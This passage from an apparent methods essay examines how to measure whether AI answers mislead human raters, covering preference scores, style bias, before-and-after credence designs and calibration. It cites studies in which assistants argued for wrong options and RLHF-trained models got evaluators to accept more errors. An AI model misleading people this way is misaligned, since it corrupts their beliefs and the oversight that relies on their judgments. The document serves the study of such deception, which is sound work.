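| Credence in B after Model 2's answer | six at 0.95, four at 0.45 | six at 0.475, four at 0.225 | six at 0.56, four at 0.45 |
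| Raters who prefer Model 2's answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Difference in scores | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mean shift toward B, Model 1 | 5 points | −22.5 points | 5 points |
| Mean shift toward B, Model 2 | 25 points | −12.5 points | 1.6 points |

The preferences are identical in all three cases. With the credences halved, both answers have moved all ten raters toward the truth. A researcher who sees only the 60–40 split can't tell whether Model 2's answer misled people badly or just lowered their credence in B by less than Model 1's did.

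Scores have two further limits. First, they are comparable only between items connected by a chain of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper about measuring the strength of preferences, gives the example of raters who compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, so the two sets of scores can't be compared. Second, the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong. If answer 1 beats answer 2 by 60 to 40 and answer 2 beats answer 3 by 60 to 40, the model implies that answer 1 beats answer 3 by about 69 to 31, but real raters may choose differently. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model then yields the choice probabilities closest to the raters' own that obey the formula, so the software reports scores even when the model is wrong.

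### From a choice rate to a gap in credence

A rater may pick an answer because it seems more likely to be correct. The rater may also like its style, length or tone. Neither reason shows how large the gap in credence is. If p is the credence an answer produces and v is how much the rater likes it for other reasons, measured in the same units, a simple model has the rater choose answer 1 when

(p₁ − p₂) + (v₁ − v₂) + noise > 0.

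The noise stands for everything that makes choices vary between raters, or between occasions for the same rater. A 0.10 difference in liking outweighs a 0.05 difference in credence.

Even if liking plays no part, the researcher needs to know the size of the noise to convert votes into a difference in credence. Suppose the noise follows the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes, with a spread of q. The chance of choosing answer 1 then depends only on (p₁ − p₂) ÷ q. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the general result that multiplying the gap and the noise by the same amount leaves every choice probability unchanged. The votes therefore can't show how large q is. A 60% choice rate means a gap of 0.41 × q, which is 4 percentage points if q is 0.1 and 20 points if q is 0.5. In the original running example, the average credence after Model 2's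 answer is 20 points higher than after Model 1's, so the conversion is right only if q is about 0.49. With all credences halved, the gap is 10 points and q has to be about 0.25.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. In the last column of the table, six raters favor Model 2's answer by 1 point each, and four favor Model 1's by 10. Model 2 therefore wins 60% of the choices, although it leaves the average rater less convinced of B than Model 1 does. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes the general point that, without an assumption about the noise, such as symmetry, a majority for one option does not establish that people value it more on average.

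They propose using response times to get around the problem, since people generally decide faster when two options differ more. If, at every moment, at least as many people have chosen option x as option y, then x has at least as high an average value, however the noise is distributed. In the last column, the four raters who favor Model 1 would probably choose first, so the condition would fail and the researcher would know not to trust the 60%. The method seems hard to apply to AI answers that take several minutes to read, because response times would mostly reflect reading speed. It would also show only which answer has more overall appeal, including how much raters like it.

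*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses the same equation to study how to learn what people value from their comparisons when they see only part of what an AI system did. Its proofs require the learner to know what people believe. Conversely, a researcher who wants to learn what people believe would need to know what they value.

### Style, length and tone

Raters' liking for an answer often has a large effect on their choice. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. When the researchers added style to their Bradley-Terry model, list items and bold text had larger coefficients than length. Adjusting for style narrowed the spread between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of ten models from 365 points to 208. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly different traits are associated with winning Chatbot Arena votes,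 on a scale where zero means no association. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. Acknowledging uncertainty scored −0.05.

Raters don't always prefer longer answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. But the answers all came from one small model with a limit of 128 tokens, which left little room for long answers.

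Statistical adjustment can't fully solve the problem, because style and substance are correlated. A list may win votes because it looks organized, or because it makes a sound explanation easier to check. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed arena, notes that an earlier style adjustment of the Arena ranking could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. The French data link winning mainly to bold text and a varied vocabulary, but they can't settle the question either. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), separating the effects of two features requires data in which they occur in every combination. If confident answers in a data set are nearly always long, no formula can determine whether confidence or length persuaded people.

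An experiment can create the missing combinations. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. The models, all very weak by current standards, summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 while seeing two answers at a time. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found factual errors, leaving out refusals:

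| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the doubling in error rate they found between the cautious and the assertive answers may be partly due to chance. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers. Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

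An assertive tone can make readers believe a false statement, and a researcher testing for deception wants to measure that change in belief, so tone isn't simply a bias to remove. Readers may also prefer an assertive answer only because it is pleasant to read, without changing their beliefs. Asking which answer they prefer doesn't distinguish these two cases, but measuring the change in their beliefs does.

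### Rating and comparing the same answers

Rating two answers separately and choosing between them often give different results, which suggests that ratings and preferences don't measure the same thing. Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better answer from pairs of the same answers or call them equal. Over 500 pairs, the two methods gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

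Most disagreements between the two methods were between a tie and a winner, which happened in 45.0% of pairs. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the cases where both picked one. Raters using the same method also disagreed with one another. One person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a half match when only one side said "equal". Ordinary disagreement between raters could account for much of the mismatch between methods.

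In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators rate each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. This probably overstates how well the two methods would agree if used separately, since people who have just rated one answer 4 and another 2 will rarely prefer the second. The researchers also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement.

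Their more useful result is that annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating. Comparisons can evidently detect differences that a coarse scale rounds away. In the running example, a five-point scale records credences of 0.55 and 0.45 both as 50, but a comparison separates the two answers that produced them. This is an advantage as long as the difference is in credence and not in layout.

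The choice of method can also change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the choice-trained model's gain was about 4 points and the rating-trained model's about 5. The method could likewise change which of two models a study finds more misleading.

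### Asking about correctness and pairing opposite answers

The easiest fix is to ask "Which answer is more likely to be correct?" instead of "Which is better?" *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar protocol, in which annotators put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. However, they also saw the reference answer, so their choices show which answer matched it, and a reader without the reference might have believed the other one. Instructions can also introduce other preferences. For example, under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators should lean slightly toward the shorter answer if two seem tied.

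Asking which answer is correct makes no sense if both argue for B, as in the running example. The two answers are right or wrong together, and a rater who has read both has a single credence in B. The rater can still say which argument was more convincing, but that question produced the uninformative 60–40 split.

The researcher can avoid this by pairing answers that can't both be correct. For example, a rater reads one model's argument for B next to the bare statement "The answer is A" and says which is more likely to be correct. This amounts to a yes/no verdict with a threshold of 0.5. In the original example, ten raters choose B after Model 1's argument and six after Model 2's. With the credences halved, nobody chooses B. The comparison now distinguishes the two cases but, like any verdict, doesn't show how far a credence is from the threshold.

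The statement for A should not include a supporting argument. If another model argues for A at length, the rater's final credence reflects both arguments, as in the debate experiments, and no longer shows how the argument for B affects someone who reads only that argument. The method is even weaker with more than two options, because a rater who picks B over A might have a credence of 0.3 in B and 0.2 in A.

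### Letting raters reject both answers

Another repair is a button for "both wrong". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show how such an option gives the scores a zero point. They treat rejection as a third item with a score of zero, so that the score of each answer becomes

ln(share who choose the answer ÷ share who reject both).

Suppose 45% of raters choose Model 2's answer, 30% choose Model 1's and 25% reject both. Model 2 then scores 0.59 and Model 1 scores 0.18. If the figures were 24%, 16% and 60% instead, the scores would be −0.92 and −1.32. The difference between the models is 0.41 in both cases, because 60% of the raters who choose an answer choose Model 2's. But the signs of the scores now show whether raters tended to find the answers acceptable.

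Zero here is the point where raters are as likely to reject an answer as to accept it. Rho and Lee let that point vary with the question, because people demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. It needn't correspond to a credence of 0.5, so the threshold problem with verdicts also arises here.

The threshold can also move over time. Chatbot Arena has a button for "both are bad", and Chen and colleagues used 1.26 million votes to see how its use changed for pairs of unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase also appeared when they compared voters with their own earlier votes, and controlling for the type of prompt hardly reduced it. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not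 change.

Relative choices were therefore more stable than absolute ones, which is a good reason to collect them. But voters may have become harsher either because they demanded higher quality or because they examined the answers more closely and noticed more flaws. Chen and colleagues describe both as being "pickier". The difference matters in a study of credences, because noticing a flaw lowers a rater's credence and raising a standard does not.

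*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three arena data sets were draws, and that draws were more common on very easy and highly objective questions. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%. A draw may mean that the question was easy and both answers were obviously right, so researchers shouldn't treat it as evidence that the two models are equally convincing in general.

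### Asking how much better

Adding graded options, such as "slightly better" and "much better", to record the size of the difference brings back the problems of rating scales. In *WorldJen* (2026), a study of video-generating models, one annotator chose "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons and another in 62.6%. The two probably used the label differently, though the second may have seen larger differences.

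Money is a less arbitrary scale than words. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that simple choices can't show how strong a preference is. Almost everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the choice rates make the two improvements look equally important. They asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took only about 6–10% longer than simple choices. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone.

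The result supports their claim that choices leave out information about strength of preference, though a model trained on amounts of money has an obvious advantage in predicting them. They also report that the amounts don't follow the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes. This is weaker evidence, because the amounts come from many different pairs, while Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise around the gap within each pair.

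The payments were hypothetical, and they measure how much an improvement matters to someone. A rater might offer a lot to correct a medical error they are only 60% sure about, and almost nothing to correct a spelling mistake they are certain of. Willingness to pay therefore can't replace a credence unless the stakes are fixed, as they are for the betting tickets in the previous section.

### Anchors with a known probability

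The scores lack a reference point of known value. Some studies take one from ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to experts' comparisons of paintings while pulling the scores toward the experts' own ratings on a five-point scale. This gives the scores a level, but that level is only as trustworthy as the ratings. Chen and colleagues instead used pairs of unchanged models as references. Subtracting the drift they measured on other pairs cut the average trend on a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their correction makes scores from different months comparable, but it doesn't show what raters believed in any month.

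Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work out how much anchoring is enough. They assume that each answer's value varies along a bell curve with its own mean and spread. They prove that comparisons alone leave both the level and the scale open, and that two fixed thresholds settle both. Their own thresholds came from the scores of other reward models and AI judges, but the method carries over to credences. A researcher could ask raters whether the answer is more likely to be correct than a ball drawn from an urn is to be red, first with 50 red balls in 100 and then with 60. If a share a₁ of raters say yes at the threshold t₁ and a share a₂ at the higher threshold t₂, then

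spread = (t₂ − t₁) ÷ (z(a₁) − z(a₂))

mean = t₁ + spread × z(a₁)

where z is the same function as in signal detection theory. If 84% say yes at 0.5 and 50% say yes at 0.6, the values of z are about 1 and 0, so the spread is 0.1 and the mean credence is 0.6.

This comparison avoids most of the problems described above, because the urn's probability is known and doesn't depend on how an answer is written. But the formula depends on the bell curve, and it fails for both models in the running example. After Model 2's answer, 60% of raters say yes at both thresholds, so the formula divides by zero. After Model 1's answer, all raters say yes at 0.5 and none do at 0.6, so both values of z are infinite.

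Using more anchors makes the bell curve unnecessary. With an urn at every percentage from 1 to 100, the shares of raters who say yes at each percentage form the acceptance curve from the section on verdicts, and that curve gives the raters' mean credence. Adding a prize for one randomly chosen row turns the procedure into the lottery method from the section on bets.

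## The belief before the answer is read

A shift in credence also depends on what raters believed before they read the answer, but researchers can't ask them the same question both times. Raters can say how likely it is that "this answer is correct" only after they have read the answer, because until then "this" has no answer to refer to.

### What to ask before there is an answer

On a multiple-choice question, raters can give a probability for each option before they read the answer and again afterward. They should cover every option both times, because asking about only one hints that it is special.

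If a question is open and has no list of options, a researcher can make one by collecting models' answers in advance and adding "something else", without telling raters where each answer came from. Seeing a wrong answer on the list may already make it seem more plausible to raters, in which case the measured shift will be slightly too small. A list doesn't help when the answer is a computer program, because nobody has a credence in a program they haven't seen. Raters have to see the program first without its explanation, and then the explanation, so the measured shift leaves out any effect the program itself had on their belief.

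Asking raters how likely the model is to get the question right measures their confidence in the model rather than their credence in each option. A rater can think the model has a 0.75 probability of being right while giving 0.5 to each of two options. If the model then answers "B" without any argument, the rater's credence in B should rise from 0.5 to 0.75 by Bayes's rule. Because a bare answer can change a rater's credence substantially, a researcher has to decide whether to count that change in the measured shift.

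### What each comparison estimates

There are four common comparisons. The last three assume that the researcher assigns raters to groups at random.

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| The same raters before and after reading | Average change between the two reports, whatever caused it |
| Raters who read the answer and raters who don't | Average effect of the whole answer |
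| Raters who read the full answer and raters who see only "The answer is B" | Average effect of the argument on people who know the model's choice |
| Raters who read Model 1's answer and raters who read Model 2's | Difference between the two models' average effects |

When the same raters report twice, their credences may change just because they have thought about the question for longer. A control group that reports twice without reading an answer shows how large this change is. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) uses this combined design and reports that people who received a chatbot's messages moved further toward the truth than a control group.

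Comparing raters who read the answer with a separate group who read nothing gives the average effect of the answer but not the number of people it misled. Suppose half the raters who read nothing have a credence of 0.3 in B and half have 0.7, while half of those who read the answer have 0.4 and half have 0.8. The answer may have raised everyone's credence by 0.1, or it may have raised half of them from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowered the other half from 0.7 to 0.4. The average increase is 0.1 either way, but the answer misled everyone in the first case and only half in the second.

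Jones and colleagues included a bare-answer group in an experiment with 420 students. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always disagreed. Some students discussed the question with GPT-4.5, while the bare-answer group saw only a line stating that the wrong option was correct. Credences shifted toward the wrong option by an average of 20 points after the line and 39 after the conversation. Not all of the roughly 19-point difference was due to the argument, because students in a conversation could also ask questions, and the instructions described the source of the advice differently.

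Comparing two models reveals the least about whether either one misled anyone. In the running example, raters' mean credence in the false option B is 0.55 after Model 1's answer and 0.75 after Model 2's. The difference is 20 points wherever the raters started, but the shifts are not:

| Starting credence in B | Model 1's mean shift | Model 2's mean shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25 points | 45 points | 20 points |
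| 0.50 | 5 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| 0.80 | −25 points | −5 points | 20 points |

In the last row, both models moved raters toward the truth on average, perhaps because their arguments for B were weak enough to raise doubts about it. A starting credence of 0.80 is quite possible if the researcher chose B because it was tempting, as Wen and colleagues did. They compared a model before and after RLHF and found that evaluators accepted more errors from the trained model, but every evaluator saw an answer, so the study doesn't show what their credences were before reading one.

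### Whether asking first changes the effect

Asking raters for a credence before they read the answer can change the shift a researcher is trying to measure. Raters may anchor on their first number or want to look consistent, and either would make the measured shift too small. They may also guess that the study is about persuasion and report a change because they think the researcher wants one, which would make the measured shift too large.

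In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed the classic test of whether asking for a credence beforehand changes an answer's effect. All four groups in his design report their credences at the end, and two also report them at the start. One group in each pair reads the answer. The researcher calculates the answer's effect on final credences in each pair and subtracts one effect from the other. Any difference beyond chance comes from having asked first.

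*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found in six survey experiments that asking twice gave much the same effects as asking once. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported a much larger test, with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. It repeated six political experiments in each panel, giving 18 comparisons, half of which were effectively Solomon designs. On average, effects were 20% smaller when people answered twice (95% confidence interval 12% to 29%).

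In the experiment closest to reading an AI answer, researchers told people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 among people on the survey site Prolific who rated their support only afterward, but by 0.068 among those who had also rated it beforehand. Asking beforehand reduced the effect less in the other two panels.

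Since effects mostly shrank, anchoring or consistency seems to have outweighed any wish to please the researchers. The one clear exception was a question about the location of a drug clinic, where asking twice raised the effect by 77% in one panel. Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their opinion had changed during the survey. Effects were 54% smaller among people who answered this correctly and only 2% smaller among the rest, as one would expect if people try to stick to a first answer they remember. But the experimental message made correct answers less common, so the two groups were no longer random samples, and Jordan and colleagues call the result suggestive.

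Many researchers put the two questions far apart so that people forget their first answer. This barely helped, as each extra item between the questions reduced the effect by about 1% of the average.

These experiments measured political opinions, so the 20% is only a rough guide to credences in factual answers. If it applied, Model 1's shift would fall from 5 points to 4 and Model 2's from 25 to 20. The models would rank the same, but the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 16.

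### When two reports are more precise than two groups

The advantage of asking twice is precision, because differences between raters that were there from the start largely cancel out. Let σ be the standard deviation of credences, the same before and after, and let ρ be the correlation between a rater's two credences. The variance of a rater's shift is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With n raters in total, the variance of the estimated mean effect is

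- 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n if everyone reads the answer and reports twice;
- 4σ² ÷ n if half read the answer and everyone reports once, at the end;
- 8σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n if half read the answer, everyone reports twice, and the researcher subtracts one group's mean shift from the other's;
- about 4σ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ n if the researcher has the same data but uses regression to adjust final credences for the starting ones.

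The standard errors below are in percentage points and assume 100 raters and a σ of 25 points, which is close to the spread in credences after raters read Model 2's answer in the running example.

| Correlation ρ | One group, two reports | Two groups, one report | Two groups, difference in shifts | Two groups, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
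| 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Measuring a single group before and after it reads the answer always gives the smallest sampling error, but the estimate includes changes that the answer didn't cause. With a control group, comparing the groups' mean shifts in credence is more precise than comparing only their final credences, but only if the correlation between initial and final credences is above 0.5. Regression adjustment avoids this problem and is the better default.

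In Jordan and colleagues' data, asking people twice, before and after they read a message, cut the standard error by a median of 49%. For the experiments with separate groups, the median was 41%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between the two answers. Most people did not change their answers after reading these short messages. An AI answer that changes many minds will usually lower the correlation and so reduce the gain in precision.

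Whether the gain is worth a 20% bias depends on the size of the effect and of the sample. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.6, the adjusted estimate has the smaller mean squared error (bias squared plus variance) as long as the true effect is below 15 points, so it would be better for Model 1's 5-point effect and worse for Model 2's 25-point effect. With 1,000 raters, random error matters less, and the break-even point falls to about 5 points. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, as does the later version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. These calculations assume that the extra questions don't reduce the number of raters. Diaz and Rossiter (2026) point out in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* that this assumption is easy to overlook.

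Each rater can also judge answers from both models. Reading Model 1's argument for B would influence how a rater judges Model 2's argument on the same question, so the two answers have to be about different questions, with half the raters starting with each model. The first answer may still affect how raters treat the second. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that if τ is the true difference between the conditions, the first round estimates τ, the second estimates τ + δ, and their average estimates τ + δ ÷ 2, where δ is the difference between the carryover effects in the two orders. Carryover that is equal in both orders therefore causes no bias.

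For example, suppose Model 2's effect is truly 20 points larger than Model 1's. Suppose also that raters who see Model 2's confident answer first trust the next answer more, which adds 6 points to Model 1's effect, and that seeing Model 1 first has no such influence. The measured difference is then 14 points in the second round and 17 overall.

Researchers often test for carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang argue against this because the test is weak. In a survey of 453 people that they reanalyzed, researchers could reliably detect an effect of 0.20 on a three-point scale, but could reliably detect carryover only if it was at least 0.34. When researchers used the test to decide whether to combine the rounds, their "95%" confidence intervals could contain the true effect as little as 43% of the time. Liu and Zhang would instead report how large the carryover would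 have to be to overturn the conclusion.

Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that, to limit carryover, researchers should withhold the correct answers until raters have finished all the questions. When students learned the correct answer after each question, an assistant that had been right four times shifted their credences by 48 points on the fifth question, compared with 19 for one that had been wrong four times. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made almost no difference.

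### Raters who start near certainty

A rater with a credence of 0.95 in B can move at most 5 points further toward it. On questions where most people already believe the false option, even a very persuasive model will therefore look nearly harmless. The upper end of the scale can also hide movement after raters read the answer. In the fact-checking task in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), reports clustered more strongly at the ends of the scale once people had seen the AI's response. Log-odds have no ceiling, but the researcher must then choose an arbitrary limit for reports of 0% and 100%. A move from 50% to 100% counts as 4.6 in natural log-odds if 100% is treated as 99%, but as 6.9 if it is treated as 99.9%.

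Research on advice often uses a measure that allows for how much room a person has to move. Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their revision covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. If we treat "The answer is B" as advice to have a credence of 1 in B, moving from 0.2 to 0.6 and moving from 0.9 to 0.95 both give a weight of 0.5, although the first shift is 40 percentage points and the second is 5. The weight can also become extreme when the first estimate is close to the advice. A rater whose credence falls from 0.99 to 0.89 gets a weight of −10, which can dominate an average.

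Fitting one weight to all the data by least squares prevents this by giving more influence to people who started further from the advice. If one rater goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and another stays at 0.9, the average of their weights is 0.25, but the pooled weight is 0.49. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a pooled weight of 0.55 for a human expert's advice on forecasts, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. Weight of advice suits forecasts, where the advice is a number, but for a test of deception it is safer to report the change in credence in points.

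Choosing questions because raters gave extreme answers creates another problem, regression to the mean. An extreme report is partly a matter of chance, so a second report will tend to be less extreme even if nothing happens in between. If two reports have the same mean and spread and correlate at r, the expected second report is

mean + r × (first report − mean).

In the bare-answer experiment, students' 95% confidence corresponds to a credence of 0.975 in the right option, while their average across all the questions was probably near 0.5, since they typically got about half of them right. If r were 0.8, the expected second credence would be 0.88, a drop of almost 10 points without any advice, which is half of the 20-point shift that Jones and colleagues measured. They do allow for students changing sides by chance, but with a formula based on initial confidence rather than a group that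 answered twice without advice. The 19 points that the conversation added are more reliable, because the researchers chose questions the same way for both groups.

### Right and wrong advice compared

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured people's probabilities before and after advice in two studies. In the first, 192 people answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then discussed each one with GPT-3.5. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Their natural log-odds for the model's answer rose by 1.51 on average when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. These shifts would raise a credence of 0.50 to 0.82 and 0.69, respectively.

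Someone who knew only that the model is right 75% of the time would multiply the odds of its answer by 3, adding 1.10 to the log-odds whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants' log-odds moved 0.80 toward the wrong answers, so they discounted them only a little. Even this may overstate the discount, because the model didn't always stick to its original answer. People chose correctly after 72 conversations in which the model's initial answer was wrong, and in 20 of those it had argued for the right option.

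The second study avoided this by showing everyone the same written answers from GPT-4, 75% of which were again correct. The 106 participants, freelancers whom the researchers had tried out on a shorter version, answered 48 questions each. They gave probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. In the group that received no further help, log-odds for the correct option rose by 1.17, about 0.77 of it during the research. With only the first and last reports, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole rise to GPT-4's answer.

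Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers while researching the questions. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but people who had never seen GPT-4's answers might also have grown more confident in the same tempting wrong options if the web pages they found supported them. Only ten people did the research without AI, and the paper reports just their overall accuracy, which was 73%, about the same as everyone else's.

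Jones and colleagues included a comparison that is missing here, a group of students who saw only a bare answer. On the first four questions, when the assistant disagreed with students who received no feedback, conversations shifted credences by 69 points if it argued for the right answer and by 41 if it argued for the wrong one. The right answer's advantage seems to have come from the conversation, not just from wrong students giving way more easily, because among students who saw a bare answer, 25% switched when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The advantage was smaller in a later experiment with GPT-5, where 78% of people accepted a right answer that contradicted their own and 63% accepted a wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

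## Mistaken beliefs and mistaken reports: what miscalibration does to the measure

Suppose raters report a probability of 0.9 that each answer in a set is correct, but only 60% of the answers are. The raters may have a credence of 0.9, in which case their beliefs are miscalibrated. Or they may have a credence of 0.6 and express it badly, in which case only their reports are miscalibrated. A calibration curve, which plots the share of correct answers against the reported probability, looks the same in both cases.

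The difference between a mistaken belief and a mistaken report matters in a test of deception. If a model's arguments give people a credence of 0.9 in answers that deserve 0.6, their overconfidence is part of what the researcher wants to measure. If their credence is 0.6 but they report 0.9, the excess is measurement error. For raters who started at 0.5, the true shift is 40 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second, but the reported shift is 40 in both. The overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found in people's ratings of AI answers could be in their beliefs or only in their reports.

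### The argument for recalibrating reports

Recalibration replaces each reported probability with the share of answers that were right when raters reported it. Every 0.9 in the example becomes 0.6. The argument for doing this needs three premises:

1. Of the answers that raters put at 0.9, 60% were right.
2. On average, raters' credences match how often the answers are right.
3. Raters who give the same report have about the same credence.

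If all three are true, a rater who reports 0.9 has a credence of about 0.6, and the researcher should use 0.6 to calculate the shift.

The researcher can establish the first premise by counting, given enough answers. (With 100 answers at 0.9, the standard error of the 60% is about 5 points.) The third premise is rarely quite true, and random error in the reports makes it false in a way that matters. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. But a model that systematically misleads people makes their credences diverge from the facts, so assuming this premise in a study of misleading answers rules out much of what the study is meant to detect.

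In the extreme case, an experiment has only wrong answers, like the two in the running example. Recalibration would then turn 0.95 into 0, because none of the answers that raters put at 0.95 would be right. The six raters whom Model 2 convinced would seem to have moved 50 points toward the truth.

Including right answers makes the result less absurd, but the bias remains. Suppose raters report 0.8 for every answer from two models, one of which is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Recalibrating each model's ratings separately gives a shift of 40 points for the first model and 10 for the second. The less accurate model looks much less persuasive, even though raters, judging by their reports, believed both equally.

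A more careful researcher could estimate the correction from ordinary general-knowledge questions and then apply it to the AI answers. The second premise then has to hold only for the ordinary questions, but people can have overconfident beliefs about those too. There is also some evidence that such corrections don't transfer well. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, describe a training program in which people received feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, as if people had simply learned to write down less extreme numbers. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, as it should have if the training had corrected a fixed habit of using the same scale badly.

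### Evidence that could separate belief from report

Koriat and colleagues divide a confidence rating into two steps. A person first arrives at a feeling of confidence and then turns it into a number, and either step can go wrong. Their experiments tested whether the first step was going wrong.

In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-option questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each option. Nobody received feedback. Overconfidence (mean reported probability minus the share of right answers) fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. If people had only been translating their feelings into the wrong numbers, writing down reasons should not have helped much.

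About 4 of the 6.3 points came from people choosing the right option more often, and 2.3 from lower reports. So the exercise seems to have changed what people believed at least as much as how sure they said they were. A second experiment made it less likely that people had just tried harder. Writing one reason for the chosen option left overconfidence almost unchanged (9.8 points before and 9.4 after), while writing one reason against it reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2. The second reduction was not statistically significant, though a related measure of calibration improved significantly. Someone who reads a one-sided AI argument is in much the same position as someone who has listed only supporting reasons, so some of the overconfidence in AI answers probably reflects what people actually believe.

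For a given set of ratings, the researcher can look for behavior that depends on credence but not on the scale. One row of the lottery method from the section on bets is enough. A rater who reported 0.9 chooses between a bet on the answer and a lottery with a 75% chance of the same prize. A rater whose credence is 0.9 should bet on the answer, and one whose credence is 0.6 should take the lottery. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be certain, yet were willing to risk money on those claims. Their willingness to bet is hard to explain if they were only using numbers carelessly.

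Bets are also biased, however. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event they consider equally probable, and even pay a significant premium to do so. A rater who reports 0.9 but has a credence of 0.7 might therefore bet on the answer rather than take the 75% lottery. Taking the lottery is thus good evidence that the report was too high, but betting on the answer is weaker evidence that it was accurate. The preference disappears when people don't feel knowledgeable, so the bias should be less of a problem on unfamiliar topics, unless the model's explanation makes raters feel like experts.

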